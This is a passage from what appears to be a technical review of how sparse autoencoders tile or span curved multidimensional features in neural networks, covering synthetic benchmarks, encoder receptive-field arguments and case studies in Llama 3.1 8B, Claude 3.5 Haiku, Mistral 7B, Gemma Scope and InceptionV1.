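| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

A budget of 64 active latents is enough to represent four 16-dimensional features at once. At that budget, the counts are close to two latents per dimension, which is what a basis needs if each axis has a positive and a negative half. The autoencoder had thousands of other latents available but did not spread these features over them, which is good evidence that TopK does not cause tiling when the budget is large enough for a basis.

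With a budget of 32 active latents, only the 16-dimensional features were not represented intact. All the features had the same average squared size, so a single coordinate accounted for the least in a 16-dimensional feature. Dropping such a coordinate adds the least error when there are too few active latents, which probably explains why these features were affected first.

The count of 646.8 includes latents that mainly represent other features but happen to overlap with this one, and the dictionary explained less than half of the variance in the subspace, so the count does not show that 647 latents neatly tile it.

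### A benchmark with 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues varied the limit on active latents more finely, on data with curved features. Their benchmark has 48 manifolds, six each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred each manifold, scaled it to the same average size so that large ones would not dominate the loss, and placed it in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise.

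The embedding dimensions range from 1 for a segment to 4 for a torus and total 126 across all 48 manifolds. The manifolds could therefore just fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping, and they overlap only because their orientations are random. This is not superposition by the paper's definition, so the benchmark is presumably easier in that respect than a language model.

Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents at nine values of k from 3 to 25. Counting dimensions gives a rough idea of what to expect. Four manifolds together have 10.5 embedding dimensions on average, and at most 16. If k is well below 10, there are too few active latents for every manifold to use a basis, and if k is above 16, there are always some left over.

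One of the three measures, restricted R², tests whether a few latents are enough to reconstruct one manifold. For inputs where that manifold is present, the procedure picks the n decoder directions that best explain its true contribution, sets all other latents to zero and decodes using only those n. A score of 1 means the n latents reproduce the contribution perfectly, while 0 means they do no better than predicting its average. A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates that a small fixed set of latents spans the manifold.

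Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10 per cent of the manifold's points. Receptive-field spread is the average distance between the points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between all points of the manifold. On a circle, the spread would be about 0.07 for a latent that fires on a 15-degree arc, 0.40 for a 90-degree arc and 0.73 for a 180-degree arc.

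A low score on these measures can mean either that the latents tile the manifold or that they form a basis of opposed halves. The k largest of 512 latents are in practice positive, so a circle needs four half-axes. Restricted R² allows only as many latents as the circle's embedding dimension, which is two, and any two of the half-axes score only 0.5. Allowing n = 4 may not help, because the procedure chooses latents by their decoder directions and removes each chosen direction from what remains to be explained. Once it has picked one half of each axis, the opposite halves appear to add nothing.

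Support size can miss narrow tiles. Its 10 per cent threshold excludes latents that belong to other manifolds, since any particular other manifold is present in only 6.4 per cent of the same inputs. But if 24 separate tiles cover a circle, each fires on only 4.2 per cent of the circle's points, so the threshold would exclude all of them too.

Bhalla and colleagues report that the autoencoder passes through three regimes as k rises: shattering at low k, spanning (which they call compact capture) at intermediate k, and dilution at high k. Although dilution occurs at high k, Goodfire describes it as conceptually between the other two, because its latents are partly shared between points.

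The paper is less clear about where the best k lies. The caption of its main benchmark figure puts the peak of restricted R² near k = 4, but an appendix figure of how the latents' firing depends on one another shows clean groups, one per manifold, at k of about 8 to 16. The second range agrees better with the dimension count, because k = 4 allows only one latent for each manifold present, and one latent cannot supply the coordinates of a point on a sphere. Restricted R² might still peak at k = 4 if concentrating a manifold's contribution in few latents raises it more than the loss of accuracy lowers it. The sweep has only one setting below 4, so there is little evidence of a decline on that side. The benchmark supports an intermediate optimum, but not a precise value for it.

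The paper is also ambiguous about what happens at low k. It defines shattered latents as local detectors, each covering its own patch of one manifold, but the captions describe the latents at low k as shared across manifolds, which is a different failure. If each manifold had its own local detectors, those latents would systematically exclude one another, producing strong dependence within each group. The appendix figure shows only weak grouping at low k, so the data support sharing better than clean local tiling. At k = 3, with four manifolds present, some sharing is unavoidable unless the autoencoder ignores a manifold.

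Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar sharing with one-dimensional features. They trained an autoencoder with a budget of 5 active latents on a model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Each latent mixed several features, and the autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true directions at the same budget. Training with too small a budget therefore favors latents that combine features.

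But in their smaller model with five features, the mixing followed the correlations between features and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. The manifolds in the benchmark are drawn almost independently, so correlation can't explain much sharing there. The smaller model's budget was only slightly too low, at 1.8 active latents for an average of two active features, and a larger shortfall might cause mixing by itself.

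Dilution at high k is easier to explain. At k = 25, the autoencoder can activate at least nine more latents than the combined dimensions of any four manifolds, and using the extra ones carries no penalty. The dictionary also has latents to spare. Representing the positive and negative halves of each of the 126 dimensions separately would take 252 of the 512 latents, leaving 260 unused. The training loss included a term that pushes inactive latents to start firing, so some of the redundancy may come from that term rather than from TopK.

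### What a dictionary needs to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a subspace recovery theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for a small set of latents to capture a manifold. Let d again be the manifold's embedding dimension. The theorem assumes that the dictionary contains d directions that span the feature subspace, and that its coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions, is below 1/(2d − 1). It also assumes that the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ (here an error bound, not the L1 constant). Under these conditions, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with those d latents, to within an error proportional to λ.

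The idealised decoder uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. At each step it adds the latent whose direction best matches the remaining error, then refits the values of all the latents chosen so far. If no two directions in the dictionary are too similar, the best match is always a latent from the correct set, so the procedure finds that set.

The coherence condition is hard to meet. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so the lines along any two decoder directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Even 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would probably fail, since the most similar pair would have a cosine of nearly 0.4.

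At most two lines in a plane can be that far apart, so a dictionary that meets the condition cannot have a third direction in the circle's plane. More generally, any d + 1 directions in a d-dimensional subspace have a coherence of at least 1/d, which is above the limit whenever d is at least 2. The theorem therefore assumes that the dictionary has a basis for the feature and no tiles alongside it. The condition also rules out the four half-axes of the circle, because opposite directions have an absolute cosine of 1. The idealised decoder doesn't need opposite directions, since its values can be negative.

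The theorem shows that capture is possible, because dictionaries that satisfy its conditions exist and a good enough decoder will use them properly. It gives no reason to expect training to find such a dictionary. Even with such a dictionary, a trained encoder may fail to find the right latents, because it chooses them in a single pass. Bhalla and colleagues call the difference between the encoder's codes and the ideal ones the amortisation gap, which their theorem does not cover.

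## When do trained autoencoders learn a basis instead?

In the L1 arguments for tiling, every activation has its best possible code, but a trained autoencoder must compute its codes in one pass. In toy experiments, such autoencoders tile a feature of fixed size but appear to learn a basis when its size varies.

### Hollow and thick spheres

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on one synthetic feature at a time, so no other feature competed for latents. Some features were hollow spheres of radius 1, in spaces of different dimensions. Others filled the shell between radii 0.5 and 2, so that each direction occurred at many intensities. The autoencoders had ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. Training ran for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001.

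The loss on the hollow circle fell as the number of latents grew into the dozens, but on hollow spheres in more dimensions it was still falling at 10,000. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss was roughly proportional to n^(−0.05) between n = 100 and n = 10,000 latents, so a hundred times as many latents lowered it by only about a fifth. Such spheres have room for many directions, since halving the spacing between directions takes about 128 times as many latents on a sphere in eight-dimensional space, compared with twice as many on a circle.

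On the thick shells, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a flat ring and 16 for an eight-dimensional shell. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a basis with a positive and a negative latent for each axis, like the four-latent spanning dictionary for a circle. They call this arguably their most important observation, because it suggests that tiling may not be a problem for real autoencoders.

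They found the same pattern with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. These runs used a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, which in its usual form is the sum of tanh(cz) over the latents. They set c to 0.1 and the penalty's weight to 1. For values of z up to 2, tanh(0.1z) is within about 1.5 per cent of 0.1z, so the penalty was nearly the same as in the L1 runs. The JumpReLU result therefore shows that the pattern holds with a different activation function, but provides little evidence about other penalties.

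### The conflict with the free-code theory

If codes can be chosen freely, a thick ring should favour tiling at least as much as a thin one. In Dorrell's argument, points on the same ray share a latent at any distance from the centre, so a thick ring needs no more latents than a circle. Extra latents also reduce the L1 penalty by an amount proportional to the radius. The theory therefore predicts that the loss on the thick ring will keep falling beyond four latents.

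The theory leaves out the encoder and therefore the amortisation gap. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that finding the ideal codes means solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation. A one-pass encoder may not find those codes.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have a nonzero amortisation gap in a setting where ideal sparse coding would succeed. In the proof, N sources are active one at a time and are compressed into fewer than N dimensions. The correct codes form a diagonal matrix of rank N, but the linear map can produce only a matrix of lower rank, and the nonlinearity cannot make up the difference. The theorem does not show how large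 the gap is for a particular feature.

A ReLU encoder can match the ideal codes for a basis but can only approximate those for finer tiles, which could steer training towards a basis.

There is some evidence that the encoder affects which dictionary an autoencoder learns. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replaced their encoders with FISTA, an iterative method for finding sparse codes. The results were still worse than those of a method that had used FISTA while learning its own dictionary, because the autoencoders had learned worse dictionaries. The experiment did not involve curved features, but it suggests that an autoencoder might learn a basis even where an ideal encoder would do better with finer tiles.

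### What the encoder can do on a ring

A calculation on the circle shows how the encoder could produce the plateau. Michaud and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

Take m latents with evenly spaced decoder directions u_j, where m is even and at least 4. Give the encoder no bias, so that each latent has the value

z_j = (4/m) · ReLU(u_j · x)

Each latent is active on half the plane. Two latents with opposite directions u and −u jointly contribute (4/m)(u · x)u, which is linear in x. Adding up these contributions over the m/2 axes gives exactly x, at every radius. On a circle of radius r, the average of ReLU(u_j · x) is r/π, so

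mean L1 cost = m · (4/m) · r/π = 4r/π

Without a bias, the sparsity penalty does not depend on the number of latents. At radius 1 it is 1.273 for four latents, as in the free-code calculation, and the same for 24 or a thousand.

Uneven spacing does not help either. In d dimensions, let latent j have any encoder weight vector w_j and any unit decoder direction D_j. Subtracting the reconstruction of −x from that of x removes the ReLU and leaves Σ (w_j · x)D_j. If the reconstruction is exact, this sum must equal 2x, which requires Σ w_j · D_j = 2d. The lengths of the encoder weight vectors must therefore add up to at least 2d. When the data are spread evenly over all directions, the mean L1 penalty is proportional to that sum of lengths. A basis with two latents per dimension reaches the minimum, and the loss in the experiments levelled off there.

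Any further gain has to come from the bias. A negative bias sets a threshold t, so the latent is active where u_j · x > t. At radius r, this region is an arc that extends arccos(t/r) to either side of the latent's direction. In the ideal dictionary of eight latents, each arc extends 45 degrees to either side, which at radius 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.707. With λ = 0.1 and Michaud and colleagues' loss, eight such latents have a loss of 0.112 on the unit circle, compared with 0.122 for four.

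The same threshold doesn't work at other radii. In the table, the encoder weights are scaled so that the average reconstruction has the right length at radius 1.

| Radius | Arc to either side | Reconstructed length, ReLU | Reconstructed length, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | silent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 45° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 69° | 6.2 | 2.4 |

At radius 0.5, no latent fires, so the autoencoder misses the feature. At radius 2, more latents fire at each point. With a ReLU, each also exceeds its threshold by far more, so the reconstruction is about three times too long. JumpReLU does better at radius 2 because it doesn't subtract the threshold from the latent's value, but it also misses the feature at radius 0.5.

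Even a 10 per cent variation in radius either way raises the best loss for the eight ReLU latents to 0.147, well above the 0.122 of a basis. Lower thresholds tolerate more variation but reduce the loss by less. For points spread evenly over the area of the ring between radius 0.5 and radius 2, the best threshold common to all latents lowers the loss by only 1 to 2 per cent compared with a basis, however many latents there are. On the unit circle, tiling can lower it by up to 20 per cent. A mixture of thresholds might do slightly better on the ring, but a gain this small would be hard to see on a loss curve.

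The calculation also weakens the case that a plateau in the loss means the autoencoder has learned a basis. Without a bias, 24 evenly spaced latents have the same loss as four, but 12 of them fire at almost every point, so a plateau can come from dilution rather than spanning. A flat loss curve shows only that extra latents don't reduce the loss, and the autoencoder may still use them. The nearly linear penalty in the JumpReLU runs would not discourage dilution either. Telling dilution from spanning requires counting the wider autoencoders' active latents or looking at their decoder directions.

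### Which receptive fields each encoder allows

The ring is an example of a more general limit. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives a latent's possible receptive fields from the form of its encoder. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is always a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, and the bias only shifts that boundary. A wedge that covers the same 45-degree sector at every radius is not a half-space, so it cannot be the receptive field of a single ReLU latent. A half-space can isolate a short arc of a circle only because the circle has no points inside it.

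TopK without an encoder bias gives different shapes. Whether a latent is among the k largest depends on comparisons such as u_1 · x > u_2 · x, which don't change when x is multiplied by a positive number. The receptive field is therefore a union of pyramids (angular sectors in two dimensions) that widen from a common corner. In the usual TopK encoder, which first subtracts a learned offset b, the corner is at b.

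TopK can therefore keep the same tiles as the intensity changes. With k = 1 and eight latents, the reconstruction error is 5 per cent of the squared length at every radius, so intensity variation does not remove the incentive to tile. Michaud and colleagues found their plateau with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and it may not hold for TopK with a small k.

This invariance holds only when the whole activation scales by the same factor. If only the circular feature weakens, latents for other features may displace its latents from the top k. BatchTopK is also sensitive to intensity because it ranks values across a batch, so an input with small values can lose active latents to other inputs.

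Hindupur and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 128-latent autoencoders on two-dimensional data. The data formed six clusters, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The inner clusters lie within the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains the centre of an inner cluster also contains the centre of an outer one. The researchers scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on all of one cluster and nowhere else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents had more flexible receptive fields and scored about equally on both, though not especially well on either.

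Hindupur and colleagues' SpaDE encoder compares an activation's distances to learned points instead of its projections onto directions. Its receptive fields are local in radius as well as in angle. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters, but it sometimes divided one cluster between several latents. If a feature varies in intensity, an encoder of this kind could split it by intensity as well as by direction.

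An encoder does not always learn the shapes it allows. In the same experiment, when more latents could be active, TopK used just two as an orthogonal basis for all the data. Since latents cannot be negative, this presumably relied on an offset that put every cluster in the positive quadrant. The smallest k was 4, more than the two dimensions of the data, so the limit on active latents did not encourage tiling.

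A second experiment tested TopK with k below the dimension of the data. It used autoencoders with 512 latents and five clusters that filled between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8, the next setting after 4. Several hundred spare latents did not make up for having too few active at once. When a feature fills many dimensions, tiling is therefore a poor substitute for a basis, even if the encoder is capable of it.

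The shapes of the encoders' receptive fields are also visible in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday manifold in Llama 3.1 8B and coloured each point by its most active latent. The regions were angular for TopK and linearly separated for L1. Latents were selective for particular days in both cases, so the L1 autoencoder separated the weekdays despite its half-space receptive fields.

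### Intensity and ripples in real features

Whether the hollow or the thick spheres model real features better depends on how much the features vary in intensity. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes "intensity as scaling" as one requirement for a multidimensional feature to be linear. Changing the intensity of a point on the manifold moves it along a ray, and the whole manifold contracts to zero as the intensity falls. Changes in meaning correspond to changes in angle. Under this definition, a circular feature fills a disc or a ring unless its intensity is constant.

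Olah argues about how to define a linear representation and does not measure any feature's intensity. Olah also doubts that the definition will last. Michaud and colleagues cite Olah's note when they call the thick shell the more realistic case, and they say that Engels and colleagues saw radial variation. But Engels and colleagues found their circles in clusters of autoencoder latents, so some of the variation may come from the autoencoder's own errors.

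Intensity may also vary more for some features than for others. For example, a text can be more or less emphatic, but a token either is "Tuesday" or is not. Bhalla and colleagues' formula for sums of manifolds has no separate factor for intensity, and the circles and spheres in their 48-manifold benchmark are hollow. If real features vary as Olah suggests, these shapes may make tiling look more common than it is, at least for ReLU encoders.

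A manifold may also bend through more dimensions than its basic shape requires. Olah suggests that a model might bend it this way to keep nearby values distinguishable, in which case variation outside the first few principal components could look like noise but still be essential. Michaud and colleagues call these bends ripples and say they are unsure how ripples would affect their results.

The head-direction curve that Franzius and colleagues found suggests that ripples could bring tiling back. It has eight coordinates, from cos φ and sin φ up to cos 4φ and sin 4φ. Consider a ReLU latent with no bias that points at one position on this curve. At an angle Δ from that position, its value is proportional to

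cos Δ + cos 2Δ + cos 3Δ + cos 4Δ

This sum is positive up to 36 degrees on either side. Elsewhere it is negative, apart from a bump between 90 and 108 degrees that reaches about 4 per cent of the peak. The latent therefore has a narrow receptive field without any threshold, and the field is the same at every intensity. On a flat circle, the same kind of latent would be active over 180 degrees.

Ripples also increase how much an L1 autoencoder can lower its loss by tiling. With the curve scaled to length 1, a basis made of the eight waves has a mean L1 norm of 2.55, twice that of a basis for a circle. At λ = 0.1 its loss is about 0.23, compared with about 0.16 for many evenly spaced local latents with the simple encoder above. Tiling could therefore still give a lower loss than such a basis when a feature varies in intensity, if the feature bends through enough dimensions.

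## What do autoencoders trained on real networks learn?

Researchers have looked for tiling in several language models and an image classifier. Most of the latents they describe are local, meaning that each is active on only part of a feature's range. It is hard to tell whether the sparsity rule made them local, because in several of these cases the network already divides the range into parts.

### Nine manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

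The broadest study is the second half of the paper by Bhalla and colleagues, who moved from their synthetic benchmark to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. A Matryoshka autoencoder is a BatchTopK autoencoder with nested sets of latents, in which the smaller sets must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

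To obtain manifolds, they wrote sentence templates and varied one quantity at a time. The temperature template was "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", filled with 150 values. Other templates covered 99 ages, 199 years, about 900 colours given as hex codes, about 4,000 geographical coordinates, and the days of the week at different times of day. They took texts that varied in formality, sentence length and political bias from existing datasets. For every text, they recorded the activation at the last token. They classified days as a circle, years as a helix, colours as a paraboloid and geography as a branching tree, and treated the rest as one-dimensional.

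They then used the restricted R² procedure from their benchmark to measure how many latents it takes to reconstruct each manifold. Averaged over manifolds and autoencoders, the variance explained kept rising as they allowed more latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. If a small fixed set of latents spanned each manifold, the curve should have levelled off much earlier.

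Three problems weaken this result. First, as in the benchmark, the procedure can miss the second half of each axis, so a late plateau can occur even when the autoencoder has learned a basis. Second, the embedding dimension of a real manifold is an estimate, and small ripples outside the main components would raise it. Third, nobody knows the manifold's true contribution to a real activation. For instance, the weekday activations also vary with the time of day in the prompt, and reconstructing that variation takes latents unrelated to weekdays.

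The behaviour of individual latents is better evidence. When Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt a manifold from a growing number of latents, each new latent filled in a local stretch, and the result approximated the curve with straight pieces. The latents' values, plotted against the underlying quantity, peaked smoothly over limited ranges, and several latents covered the same range. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime, where the latents are too numerous to count as a basis and overlap too much to count as shattered.

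### Which autoencoders the verdict covers

Bhalla and colleagues analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in held-out activations. Of the 25 they list, 16 met this threshold. The threshold separates the autoencoders by sparsity but hardly by quality, since the nine that failed all explained between 84.1 and 84.9 per cent.

| Target number of active latents | Trained | Kept |
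|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 3 |
| 128 | 8 | 5 |
| 256 | 6 | 6 |
| No target (L1) | 5 | 2 |

The selection keeps every autoencoder with a budget of 256 but only half of those with a budget of 64. In the synthetic benchmark, dilution occurred when the budget was too large, so the selection favours the settings in which dilution is most likely. The study also has no autoencoder with a budget below 64.

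The threshold also makes it difficult to compare sparsity rules. All the TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders that pass have 32,768 latents, whereas both L1 autoencoders that pass have 65,536, so any difference between L1 and TopK could come from dictionary size. One of the two L1 autoencoders is also an outlier. It explains 96.1 per cent of the variance, far more than any other, despite having the heaviest penalty in the list, which would normally make reconstruction worse.

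### Latents that repeat every ten years

The years are the paper's main example of local latents. For each autoencoder, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most important latents against the year. In most autoencoders, some of these latents tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

A latent that fires in 1907, 1917 and 1927 can be local on the manifold even though it is not local in time. If the helix makes one turn per decade, such a latent covers the same arc of every turn, so it tiles the circular part of the helix and ignores the height. A ReLU latent can do this because a flat boundary parallel to the helix's axis cuts off the same arc each time. Ten latents for the last digit of the year and 20 for the decade can distinguish 200 years, while one tile per year would take 200 latents.

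But Llama 3.1's tokeniser offers a simpler explanation. It splits numbers from the left into pieces of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". The prompts end with the year, so the study recorded the model's activations on the final digit, just after a token that gives the decade. One latent for the current token "7" and another for the previous token "198" would produce the same plots, whether or not the model arranges years along a helix.

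The weekday prompts have a similar problem, since they end with the name of the day. The temperature, age and colour prompts end with the same words whatever the value, so local latents for these features can't simply be detecting the current token. This makes them better evidence of tiling. These latents include the "cold weather" and "extreme heat" latents that Goodfire describes. For colour, however, Bhalla and colleagues describe the latents' selectivity across hues as mixed.

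### Different latents, similar geometry

If latents are tiles, two autoencoders trained on the same activations might well place them differently. Bhalla and colleagues compared their autoencoders using optimal transport, a method that pairs up the items in two sets with the least total mismatch. The decoder directions matched poorly. The latents' values on random text matched slightly better, but still showed no clear agreement. When the comparison used only points from one manifold, the autoencoders matched closely. Their latents differed, but the latents' joint values arranged the manifold's points in much the same way.

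Earlier work found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents, and manifolds offer one explanation. On an evenly covered circle, the L1 loss is the same wherever the first tile goes, so the initialization can determine its position. But the axes of a basis can rotate just as freely, so we should expect autoencoders to learn different individual latents whether they tile the manifold or span it, as the authors note.

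The agreement on geometry is not very surprising either. An autoencoder that reconstructs a manifold accurately must give different codes to distant points, and a small change in the activation usually changes the code only a little. Points that are close together in one accurate autoencoder's codes should therefore tend to be close together in another's. The result still matters for interpretation, because it suggests that a finding about the whole set of latents is more likely to hold in another autoencoder than a finding about a single latent.

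### Ten latents for a character count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed case. It stud​ies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires the model to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

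A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten latents varied smoothly and strongly with the character count when each latent's value was averaged at every count. In the paper's main example, one latent fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Latents for higher counts had wider receptive fields. At most counts, two latents were active.

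Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 mean vectors lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 per cent of their variance. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near their decoder directions.

Ten latents tile the count, with two active at a time. A general basis of half-axes for six dimensions would need 12 latents, with about six active at a time, though its reconstruction would be slightly more exact. Tiling needs few latents here because the curve, although it bends, has an intrinsic dimension of only 1.

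The latents for the character count also show little sign of the endless splitting that the L1 penalty rewards in theory. Ten latents cover the whole range, although millions of others were available. The search may have missed some, since it looked for smooth profiles with large variation, and the researchers report that some latents split further according to the width of the line. Still, they found the same family in dictionaries of different sizes. The tiles may be coarse partly because the representation is imprecise. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the activation had a typical error of about five characters, so tiles much narrower than these would mostly have followed noise.

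Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the manifold as two descriptions of the same object, and do not regard the tiles as a mistake. The count can be described either by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position along the curve. The values of two neighbouring latents fix a point on the stretch of curve between their directions, so they act as local coordinates for translating between the two descriptions.

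The latents helped the researchers find the mechanism, and the curve made it easier to explain. Some attention heads, which compare and move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width at a fixed offset. The match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain. This one rotation becomes many separate interactions when described through latents, and the researchers call the extra work a "complexity tax". Bhalla and colleagues are more critical of tiling, largely because they consider an analyst who does not yet know that the latents belong together. The researchers who studied the character count knew which variable to sort the latents by.

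This is the best evidence that the borders between tiles come from the dictionary rather than the network. The rotation acts on the whole curve, which passes through 150 counts without breaking into ten compartments. The curve also affects behaviour, since replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation that contains it with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

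This doesn't show that the sparsity penalty made the latents local. The count curve ripples through several dimensions, much like the head-direction curve in the simulation by Franzius and colleagues, where ICA found mostly single-peaked components even though it had no more components than dimensions. Here there are ten latents in a six-dimensional subspace, so a penalty might explain at most the four extra latents.

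### Seventy-seven latents for twelve months

Dalili and Mahdavi give a much larger count for the months of the year in Mistral 7B. They selected 77 latents that respond to month names in the autoencoder that Engels and colleagues published for this model. In their own dictionary, which switches each group of eight latents on or off together, they selected eight groups. The averages for the 12 months form a complete ring, in calendar order, inside one of these groups.

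Under the selection rule in their appendix, a latent or group qualifies if it fires on at least 20 per cent of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1 per cent of background tokens. A latent can qualify whether it fires on one month, half of them or all of them. The rule does not test whether the decoder direction lies in the plane of the ring, and some of the 77 may represent how a month is used, such as whether it is part of a full date, rather than its place in the year. The count therefore measures how many latents specialise in month names, not how many tile the circle.

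The eight groups contain 64 decoder directions, not many fewer than the flat autoencoder's 77, so the counts of 77 and eight are not directly comparable. The group dictionary has half as many latents as the flat autoencoder's 65,536, so months take up a larger share of its directions. The flat autoencoder also has about 285 latents active per token, compared with 80 in the group dictionary.

The distribution of activity gives more evidence about tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi identified the latent that contributed most at each point of the ring and found 12 in all, as many as there are months. These 12 latents account for only 28 per cent of the selected latents' total activity on month names. In the group dictionary, the largest contributor at each point is one of two groups, which together account for 67 per cent. The flat autoencoder thus spreads the months over many latents that are not the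 largest contributor at any point, which fits dilution. But the months are 12 separate words, so a dictionary with one main latent per month may describe the model correctly.

Dalili and Mahdavi also looked for redundancy without choosing a concept in advance. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to account for 80 per cent of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in the Mistral autoencoder and 2.18 in one for GPT-2. A circle covered by 24 evenly spaced tiles would have a ratio of 12. A cluster of equally similar directions with no shared plane would have a ratio of about 1.3, because the measure stops at 80 per cent. These results suggest some redundancy, but the typical cluster is far less redundant than a finely tiled circle. A few heavily tiled manifolds could exist without affecting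 the median.

### Few near-duplicates in Gemma Scope

If an autoencoder used huge numbers of latents to represent a simple manifold, neighbouring decoder directions would be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each latent, they found the other latent with the most similar decoder direction and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical.

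The cosines were clearly higher than random directions would give, but very few were close to 1. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in an autoencoder with about 262,000 latents. In every case the neighbour was dead, meaning that it didn't fire once in more than 250 million tokens, so it can't be tiling anything. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold there before training switched off one latent in each pair, but they don't test this.

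These measurements are evidence against the worst case, in which a common manifold absorbs thousands of closely packed latents, but they are weak evidence about coarser tiling. A cosine of 0.97 is an angle of 14 degrees, so a circle would need at least 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours came that close. With eight latents, which already provide most of the reduction in L1 loss, the cosine between neighbours is only 0.71. In higher dimensions, even a very large number of tiles could go undetected. If 10,000 directions are scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, the typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.94. The Gemma Scope result is therefore compatible with the broad, overlapping latents in Llama.

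Michaud and colleagues found more near-duplicates in an L1 autoencoder with 7,680 latents, trained on an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a very high cosine similarity with another latent. Tiling could cause this, but so could duplication. If two latents have the same direction and each takes half of the value, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty are the same as with one latent. A penalty on the number of active latents, such as the one used for Gemma Scope, discourages such pairs because it increases with each active latent.

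Cosines alone can't distinguish duplicates from neighbouring tiles. Duplicates should fire on the same inputs, whereas neighbouring tiles should take over from each other as the feature's value changes. The contrast between Gemma 2 and InceptionV1 is also not good evidence that image models have more tiled manifolds, because the two autoencoders differ in penalty and size as well as in the network they were trained on.

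### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 also provides direct evidence of how latents divide up a continuous feature. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of early-layer neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron preferred a different orientation, and there were gaps between the orientations they covered. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, recounts that Gorton (2024) then used sparse autoencoders to recover curve detectors that had no neuron of their own. At the time, this was a success for sparse autoencoders, because they had found units that researchers expected but could not see among the neurons.

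Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) reinterpret the result in *Structuring Sparsity*. They showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation and compared the responses of neurons, TopK latents and one group of 16 latents from a dictionary with group sparsity. Each neuron and each TopK latent responded to a narrow range of orientations. The group stayed active through the full 360 degrees, and its values traced a closed loop. On this interpretation, the "missing" detectors were extra tiles on an orientation manifold that the neurons had covered only coarsely.

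Fel and colleagues split the loop into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn of the curve. The first three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, so the loop is not a flat circle. Like the character count, orientation has one free parameter and follows a path that bends through several dimensions.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the multiplicity of latents is an artefact of the autoencoder and "not a property of the network". This is hard to accept in full because the network's own neurons also respond to narrow wedges, even though they were trained without an autoencoder's sparsity penalty.

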